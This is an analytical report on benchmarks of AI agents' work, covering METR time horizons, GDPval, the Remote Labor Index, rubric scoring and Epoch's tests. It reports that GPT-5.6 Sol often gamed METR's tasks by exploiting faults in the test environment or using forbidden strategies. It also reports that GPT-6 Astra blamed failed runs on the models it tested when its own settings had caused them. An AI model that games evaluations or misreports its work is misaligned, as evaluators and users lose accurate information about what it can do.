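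By May 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the best models reliably. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had noted in January that the latest models could do all but a few of them. An estimate above 16 hours depends heavily on those few failures and on the assumption that the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape where there are hardly any tasks to check it.

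### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The model gamed the test more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as gamed if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated those runs.

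| Treatment of gamed runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A gamed run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure assumes the model could not, which may make the horizon too short, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. When METR left gamed runs out, it had no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

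METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The strictest count is the most relevant to someone who wants a job done, since they can't use a gamed result. It is less helpful for estimating what the model could do if it followed the rules. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model games a test, so another harness might have produced a different count.

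METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish the report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The update of November 2026

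*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of measurements on 20 November, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update added tasks that were more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, doubling at a roughly steady pace. Progress was clearest on tasks where a program can check the result.

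Models did worse at work that calls for judgment. In one task, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is work METR's own researchers do. The researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, whereas it had placed the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". If the bar stands for a competent attempt, Opus 5.5 could reach it without producing anything METR would use.

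The difference between coding and judgment probably comes partly from training. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts to make later ones more likely to succeed. This works well in coding and mathematics because software can check thousands of answers. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The original time-horizon tasks all had automatic scoring, so they tested agents on the kind of work that developers can most easily train them to do.

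Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Timing people is also less informative for such tasks. A programmer has finished when the program passes its tests, but someone designing an evaluation can stop after an hour or continue for a month, and experts may disagree about which version is better. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies open-ended evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said the field needs much more work of this kind.

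### Objections to the measure

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects, among other things, that the tasks are unrealistic, and cites METR's own list of how they differ from real jobs: a program scores the work, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes.

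METR agrees with this description. In its 2025 paper, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its reviews of agents' patches suggested the same. METR defends the method by noting that it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the longest horizon were 12 hours and the range were only two orders of magnitude, the shortest would be about seven minutes.

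METR's reply therefore supports using the chart to follow progress on well-specified technical tasks, but not to predict what an agent can do in a particular job. Even the trend may not hold for all kinds of work. The analysis has failed on freelance projects, and Naam argues from company records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter and growing more slowly.

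Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. METR says that they are skilled professionals and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This suggests they were competent, but not that they were typical, and an average from a few people per task can still be misleading.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times could affect METR's results. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than the right comparison group, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who failed would have needed longer to succeed. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version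 of the analysis.

The trend is more robust because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount raises or lowers every model's horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with difficulty would be more serious. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and the newest models would get horizons that are too low. Progress would then be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

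METR's contractors also lack an experienced employee's knowledge of the project, which probably makes them slower. If a regular employee could finish in four hours what took the contractors 12, a 12-hour horizon would represent only half a day's work for that employer. METR replies that the comparison is fair because agents also lack this knowledge, and it suggests imagining a new hire or freelance contractor instead of an experienced employee. This is a good answer for comparing models, but an employer deciding whether to give an agent an experienced person's work would still need to allow for the difference.

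Critics also object to the 50% success threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the May 2026 chart, Marcus argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart requiring only 50% success does not address it. He adds that METR's tasks would still have room to measure progress if METR required 80% or 95% success.

METR publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It expects the same trend at higher reliability, but says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to time people accurately, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

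Any estimate of Opus 4.6's 99% time horizon would be very uncertain because it depends on which curve is extended. The original curve reaches 99% success at tasks that take a person about 19 seconds. A logistic curve through the adjusted horizons of eight hours and two hours 20 minutes reaches 99% at nearly nine minutes, about 27 times as long. METR's tasks cannot yet show which estimate is closer to the truth.

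## Agents' finished work compared with a professional's

METR's original time-horizon tasks all needed a program that could score the result, which rules out most jobs that end in a report, a design or a video. In OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people instead compare the agent's work with what a professional produced from the same brief. GDPval covers office work, and the Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks but on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. By November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 41.3%.

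### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 with 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. OpenAI chose occupations whose work is largely digital from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, as Brand and Burnham explain in their review for Epoch AI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and about five people contributed to each one. OpenAI has made 220 of the tasks public.

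In one GDPval task, the agent plays an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer preparing a quote for a prospective client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and hands in an Excel file. An expert then compares this file with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. People took seven hours on average to complete a GDPval task.

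GDPval supplies the context for every task and allows a single attempt. It doesn't include other things an account manager might have to do, such as asking a client what they meant, checking the company's discount policy or revising a quote after a phone call.

At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. With the same share of ties, two equally good professionals compared with each other would each win 43% of the time, for a win-and-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above this level, so experts clearly preferred its work to the professionals' on these tasks.

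OpenAI's experts may not have preferred the work for the reasons a customer would. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI gets them to judge as paying customers instead of by superficial features. OpenAI's launch results make this a reasonable worry. Claude Opus 4.1 won more often overall than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude stood out for appearance, such as formatting and slide layout.

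Some tasks have also become easier with time. More than half of the tasks involve web research, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but an agent can now look up what happened.

Human grading is expensive, so outsiders have tended to use a cheaper version. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models on GDPval's 220 public tasks and has Gemini 3 Pro compare their outputs with one another. The resulting ranking doesn't measure how often any model matches a professional, because the comparison includes no human work. OpenAI has also built a GDPval v2 for internal use.

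In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to the choice of occupations. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2, so a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but it would be a poor way to find out how much ordinary office work agents can do, which is closer to what GDPval measures.

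### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI created the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork and dropped those that require physical labour, take a long time to show results (such as improving a site's search ranking) or produce nothing that an evaluator can inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming).

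The researchers then recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They also contacted people whose work they had found online, and commissioned a few projects. After removing projects that needed conversation with a client or had missing materials, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

The projects took the professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, for which they charged about $144,000. The average project took 28.9 hours, but the median was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200, so a minority of large projects accounts for much of the total. One of the longest, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations of their features, took its creator 60 hours.

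The agent receives the brief and the client's files and, as in GDPval, submits its work once. A human evaluator then studies the brief, the files and both deliverables, and chooses one of three verdicts on the agent's work:

1. A reasonable client would not accept it, because it meets the brief less well than the professional's or is of much lower quality.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
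3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet a rubric's requirements and still fall short of professional standards.

At launch, evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. That is weak evidence of how well they handled close calls, because almost every deliverable failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would give the same verdict on about 95% of them. At an automation rate of 41%, random verdicts would match only about half the time, so a high agreement rate would be much stronger evidence.

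Human freelancers would not score 100% on this test either. If two equally skilled people did every project, each would equal or beat the other on somewhat more than half of the projects, depending on the number of ties. A typical freelancer might do worse, since people selling samples of their past work have reason to choose good ones. In its study of software patches, METR could correct for strict reviewers because it had also shown them patches written by humans. A similar correction here would require a second freelancer to attempt each project.

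### A floor plan and a bathroom

In one architecture project, the client supplied 12 files, including a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts, and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model from the measurements and then use software to make images of it, called renders, so that they show a room that would fit the space.

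The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, shows what three agents delivered. GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator. The agent's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials, so a client who liked the picture would have had no matching design to build from.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both did better, and Fable 5 had the most accurate plan and the most detailed model of the three. The center still judged that a client would not accept Fable 5's work as finished. It reached the same conclusion about Fable 5's animated advertisement for a tree-care company and its redesign of an engagement ring. The ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but a jeweller would notice the crude, rounded prongs holding the stone.

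### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Each project is worth about 0.4 percentage points, so the published rates convert easily into numbers of projects.

| Date | Highest-scoring agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

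The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.

The November figures come from the index's 10 November leaderboard, as reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 17.9%. Human professionals judged the work, and Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, runs the manual evaluations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated one day before the leaderboard, so the evaluators presumably had Fable 5.2's deliverables before the model's release.

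With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about six points either way, which is small compared with its lead of 20 points. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart, so their order means little.

The agents' working conditions improved over the same period. According to Brand and Burnham, the harnesses the researchers built for the launch gave models one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The researchers then installed more programs and extended the time limit considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

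In the July round, each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, and added a tool that let the models take screenshots, click and type.

The center also added a critic because agents tended to overrate their own output. The critic was a separate agent that opened each deliverable, compared it with the brief and listed faults. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The center says the critic improved results and let agents use a larger budget to produce better work, but it did not measure the critic's effect separately from the effects of the budget or the other changes.

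The increase from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better harness. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in the July harness, where Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also cost more per token, and the center set both limits so that most projects would finish within them.

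The jump from 43 projects with Fable 5.1 to 99 with Fable 5.2 is harder to explain. Anthropic lists vision among its improvements, which would help an agent notice faults in a drawing or a render. It also lowered the price, so a fixed budget would buy more revisions. Changes to the harness could also have contributed.

When the Center for AI Safety announced the November result, it wrote that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people. The doubling rate is right, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, in just over a year. But Welingelichte Kringen notes that the claim about remote work is a prediction, and that a percentage cannot keep doubling. One more doubling would bring the score to 83%, and a second would take it past 100%. Some of the early growth also came from giving agents better conditions,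 which would be hard to repeat on the same scale.

Whether agents are cheaper than professionals depends on who pays for the failed projects. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 limit on each of the 240 projects, the bill would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 it completed. The professionals charged an average of $633. Most projects finished below the limit, so the real cost was lower. At November's success rate, the same $36,000 would come to about $360 per completed project. The buyer would still have to pay someone to check which deliverables were usable.

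Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with a figure they call autoflation. For each project they take the cheaper of the human's price, H, and the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, A:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of min(H, A)) / (sum of H)

If every agent fails a project, A counts as infinite and the formula uses the human's price. Suppose an agent attempts two $200 projects for $50 each and succeeds at one. The formula gives a total of $250, which is 37.5% less than the $400 a human would charge for both. But a client who tried the agent on both would spend $300 and save only 25%, because the failed attempt also costs $50.

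### An automated judge that accepted too much

Checking these deliverables takes skilled people a long time, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to do it. This automated judge inspects the agent's and the professional's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers calibrated the judge on deliverables from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the agent product Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these, so they adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. The researchers then ran the judge on work from two newer models.

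| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results. The judge accepted GPT-5.5's deliverables on 43 projects, while people accepted them on 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong by the human standard. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 acceptances were wrong.

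The judge did rank the models much as people had, placing both newer models far above the earlier ones and Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was less accurate about the size of the gaps between models. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's, but the judge accepted only about 5% more.

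The center's explanation is that judging this work requires the skills that agents lack when doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom render, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the room's shape. A judge that can't operate the software reliably will probably rely on the picture.

The calibration could not have revealed this problem, because a judge can match the overall rate of 3.3% by accepting about the right number of deliverables, even if they are the wrong ones. Most early deliverables probably had obvious faults. As agents get better at making work that looks finished, more of the remaining faults are the kind the judge misses.

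Automated judges do better when the question is narrower. The judge for *APEX-Accounting* nearly always agreed with experts, but it only had to decide whether a written answer met one stated requirement. On GDPval, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and concluded that the grader could not fully replace experts. An automated judge can therefore help researchers see which of two agents is better, but it may accept a new model's work several times as often as it should.

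### No drop in success on longer projects

METR's time horizons depend on agents failing more often at tasks that take people longer. By July 2026, agents were completing enough freelance projects for the Center for AI Safety to check whether the same was true of its index. It grouped the projects by how long the professional had worked and calculated each model's success rate in each group. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

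METR's formula can't usefully describe such a pattern. In it, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and was about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. If success barely changes with length, b must be close to zero. With b at 0.05 and a success rate of 15.8% on a project of median length, 11.5 hours, the formula gives a 50% time horizon of about a tenth of a billionth of a second, which doesn't measure what the agent can do. If success rises with length, b is negative, and the horizon becomes the length of the shortest project on which the agent is likely to succeed.

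The center thinks the kind of work matters more than its length. In July, agents still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They could finish other work, including some digital art and coding, in minutes when it would take a person hours. Among METR's mostly technical tasks, longer ones often have more steps that depend on one another. But a freelance animation can take a week because it has hundreds of frames to adjust, and software may handle those quickly.

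Length could still matter within a single kind of work. If the longer projects included more of the work that agents do well, the overall line could be flat even though long logo projects, for example, were harder than short ones. Errors in the freelancers' reported hours would also make any real decline look smaller, though Brand and Burnham found that the hours correlate well with the prices. And Fable 5 had completed only 38 projects, which leaves few successes in each group. The 99 that Fable 5.2 completed would allow a better test.

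How long a freelance job would take a person is therefore a poor guide to whether to give it to an agent. An agent that can do a programming job that would take a person ten hours may still be unable to transcribe a short song.

### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at about the same time, so progress between models can't explain the gap. In their review, Brand and Burnham identify several differences between the benchmarks, but no experiment has separated the effects of those differences.

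GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, and end in documents, spreadsheets or presentations. Models can produce all of these from text and code. The Remote Labor Index requires video, audio, 3D models and technical drawings. One client wanted "Singin' in the Rain" arranged for a particular set of instruments from only a recording. Models are generally weaker at work that depends on seeing and hearing than at work with text.

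Limited software widened the gap. A web search tool and a program for running code are enough for most GDPval tasks. On the index, agents lacked Photoshop and had to use FreeCAD instead of Fusion 360, a common product design program, because neither Photoshop nor Fusion 360 runs on Linux. In another harness, models made videos by calling Google's Veo 3 Preview, which often garbled written words, so an agent could plan an advertisement well and still fail.

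Both benchmarks give the agent just a short brief and a folder of files, so context probably explains little of the difference. Freelancers often work from that little, but office workers in GDPval's occupations seldom do, so the setup is more realistic on the index.

The evaluators also answer different questions. On GDPval, they choose the deliverable they prefer, so an agent's work can win despite a serious fault if the human's is worse. On the index, the agent's work must be acceptable to a client and match the professional's. A floor plan with one wrong dimension might be unacceptable even if the rest were excellent. The human deliverables may also differ in quality, since most of those in the index came from paid jobs, while professionals produced GDPval's for the benchmark.

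Brand and Burnham also thought that longer projects helped explain the low scores on the index, where projects average 29 hours compared with seven on GDPval. The center's later finding makes that less likely. If agents do no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones, length alone is unlikely to explain the difference in scores between the two benchmarks.

The November 2026 results suggest that agents' performance depends largely on the kind of work. According to Welingelichte Kringen, citing Scale AI, the work agents do best on the index is sound effects, logos and advertisements, written reports, and finding and organising data. Reports and data are also typical of GDPval. Agents still struggle most with projects in which many files have to fit together, such as construction drawings or a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side. They also often fail the programming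 projects, even though the same models do well on coding benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly run tests on the code, whereas an evaluator on the index opens the finished website or game and decides whether a client would accept it.

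## Professional tasks marked against a checklist

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index need experts' time to evaluate each new model. With a rubric, experts do most of the work only once, and a program or an automated judge can then mark any number of agents. The Remote Labor Index abandoned rubrics, but many other benchmarks of professional work depend on them.

### Average credit and full passes

Researchers turn rubric marks into a score in two main ways. Average credit, also called partial credit, is the share of requirements the agent met, often with more weight for the important ones. The full-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement.

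Suppose every task has 20 requirements and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one. On average, it earns 95% of the credit. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 36% chance of meeting all 20 requirements (0.95^20). To meet all 20 on 90% of tasks, it would need about a 99.5% chance of meeting each one.

Mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that opens the wrong year's accounts, for example, will get many figures wrong in the same task. For a given average credit, this clustering leaves more tasks free of errors. In an extreme case, an agent could do 95 tasks out of 100 perfectly and get nothing right on the other five, for a full-pass rate of 95%. Another agent could miss one of 20 equally weighted requirements on every task and never pass. Both would have average credit of 95%, so the average alone does not determine the full-pass rate.

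The two measures can differ greatly. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of requirements than any other model on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. As in Mercor's APEX-Agents, the agent has to find the relevant material itself, in this case among thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files from simulated projects that last several weeks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could only have found by combining several sources. Missing one such detail lowers the share of requirements met only slightly, but it prevents the task from counting as a full pass.

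Headlines often report a model's average score on a checklist without identifying it as an average. In November 2026, Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis published the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, whose 200 tasks would each take a specialist three to eight hours. In one, the agent receives floor plans, cross-sections and elevations of a five-storey building and has to find doors and windows that don't match between drawings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6%, Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%, which were the three highest scores. According to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), these figures are the weighted share of the harder requirements that each model met, not the share of projects it completed without a mistake. The differences between the three are too small to rank them.

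### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, built a much larger collection of tasks called Agents' Last Exam. They took the US government's classification of occupations, grouped those that involve similar computer work, and left out sectors whose main work isn't digital. More than 250 professionals helped to write tasks for the resulting 55 fields.

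An expert submits a completed project that generally took days or weeks. The submission includes the input files, the software a professional would use, the expected deliverable and a way to check it. Reviewers accept the submission or send it back for changes. Engineers turn the accepted project into a task an agent can run, then try it out themselves. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct and that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient.

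Each task has to be a whole job with a checkable result. Adding a colour filter to a video is too small, but moving a running cheetah into a video of another race is acceptable, because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out of each frame and match the colours. The team rejects an open brief to design a role-playing game with monsters, since nobody could objectively judge whether the result was right. It accepts a brief to reproduce a particular game, because a program can play both versions with the same inputs and compare them.

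At its launch in June 2026, the collection had 1,490 task instances, 323 of which were still awaiting final checks. An instance is one set of input files with its matching answer. There are fewer distinct jobs than instances because a job can have several. One manufacturing job has 18, each with a different part to machine. Sun and colleagues made only 150 instances public, to limit contamination, and plan to gradually replace them with private ones.

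The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running Windows or Linux. It can type commands, or look at the screen and use a mouse and keyboard. The machine has one folder of input files that the agent can read but not change, one of installed software, and one for its output. A fourth folder holds the reference answer, which the agent can't see. Each run can last up to five hours.

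A scoring program then compares the output with the reference and gives a mark between 0 and 1. Most often, the work must first meet a basic condition. For example, a planned path for a cutting tool scores zero if the tool would hit something. Otherwise, the mark depends on how closely the machined surface would match the reference. Sun and colleagues avoid using a language model as a judge where a program can do the scoring. For a video or a picture, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about what is visible, and a program adds up the answers.

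The public tasks fall into three tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that leading agents can partly do, Full-Spectrum has 55, with at least one from every field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. The table gives each agent's full-pass rate, followed by its average credit.

| Harness and model | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% / 64.7% | 22.7% / 36.0% | 0% / 11.2% |
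| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% / 67.4% | 23.6% / 41.1% | 2.6% / 12.8% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% / 63.4% | 20.9% / 34.1% | 0% / 5.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 26.9% / 60.2% | 10.9% / 27.5% | 0% / 5.2% |

Sun and colleagues report that Codex with GPT-5.5, the strongest combination, scores below 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest. Those scores count only full passes. Its average credit was 64.7% on the easiest tier and 11.2% on the hardest. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. On the easiest tier, ALE-Claw, a simple harness that the team wrote, earned more average credit than Codex with the same model, but fewer full passes. ALE-Claw's 2.6% on the hardest tier represents a single task.

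Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Code with an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Graphical programs are the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents usually tried to do the work by writing scripts. This may be partly because developers give models far more practice with code than with specialist desktop software.

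The November 2026 standings come from OpenAI and report average credit. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points more than Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which puts Fable 5.2 0.3 points behind the older OpenAI model. These figures don't show which model completes more tasks in full.

The two scores also cover slightly different tasks. Astra's is for all 122 tasks then on the leaderboard, while Fable 5.2's is for 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. This difference probably doesn't explain Astra's lead. With full marks on all nine, Fable 5.2 would have caught up only if its average on the other 113 was below about 25%, and Fable 5 had already averaged about 40% across the three tiers in June.

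OpenAI's claim about cost is weaker. It says Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2, but it ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting and Astra at "xhigh". The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, sees no good reason for running Fable 5.2 at its maximum.

### Tasks that workers want to hand over

The experts behind Agents' Last Exam chose which of their past projects to submit. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started instead from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like an AI agent to take over each duty in their job. Its 130 tasks come from 35 occupations whose workers were, on average, willing to delegate.

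Choosing tasks this way changes what agents have to do. In one GDPval task, a reporter receives a packet of sources and edits a story. But reporters most wanted to hand over checking facts against reference material, so in the JobBench task the agent receives several years of water-quality data and official guidance. It has to verify where pollution exceeded the limits, identify the communities at greatest risk, and prepare material for publication. A GDPval task for a technical salesperson is to revise a quote. In the JobBench version, the agent has to assemble a whole bid from the customer's request, a site survey, internal prices and a competitor's quote, and check the certifications.

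Li and colleagues limited what workers could choose. They favoured occupations with a large total wage bill and kept only duties that an agent could do on a computer and a judge could mark. The result covers what people would like to delegate, but only within the kinds of work that benchmarks can already handle.

The marking is stricter than average credit. Tasks have an average of about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. A chain might require the agent to find the right figure, compare it with the right limit and draw the right conclusion. The agent earns a chain's marks only if it satisfies every criterion, so it gets nothing for finding the correct figure and then misinterpreting it. If the 20 requirements in the earlier example formed four chains of five, an agent that met each requirement 95% of the time would complete a chain about 77% of the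 time. Its score would therefore fall between its average credit of 95% and its full-pass rate of 36%.

On the 65 harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 scored 42.7% in Codex. No model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19%. These models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

Li and colleagues point out that models scoring above 70% on GDPval score below 40% on these tasks. They attribute the gap to the reasoning the tasks require, and they may be right. But the chains would lower scores even if the work were no harder, and GDPval compares an agent with a person instead of using a rubric. Marking the same answers with and without the chains would help to separate their effect from that of harder work.

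A low score may matter more for these duties than for others. A reporter delegates fact-checking to avoid doing it, but if the agent gets half of the chains wrong and the reporter doesn't know which half, the reporter has to recheck them all.

### An employer tests its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents more directly by giving them its own staff's work and judging the results as it would judge an employee's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three of his own tasks that the researcher Anson Ho gave to agents in February 2026. One was to rebuild an interactive website for a complicated economic model. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were very different from the original's.

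For another task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds, but the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its newsletter. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, transferred the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes. Ho gave each task at most a 10% chance of being solved by the end of the year.

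Epoch then expanded the idea into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could hand that task over to the model.

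None of the tasks reached that standard. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every deliverable, or sent it back for changes, if an employee had submitted it. The 65% also doesn't mean that the agents saved 65% of the work, because they may have met the easier requirements, and someone still has to find and correct each mistake.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment that tested other models. It gave those models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own settings had caused them. Even if the rest of the experiment was competent, this mistake made its main conclusion useless, and a researcher who relied on the write-up could have designed the full study around a false result.

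Agents did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphics and asked for a new one. The agent put so much information in the chart that it was hard to read, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

However, Epoch removed a more basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. It now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch evidently didn't need perfect reliability, probably because a person can quickly check a simple chart.

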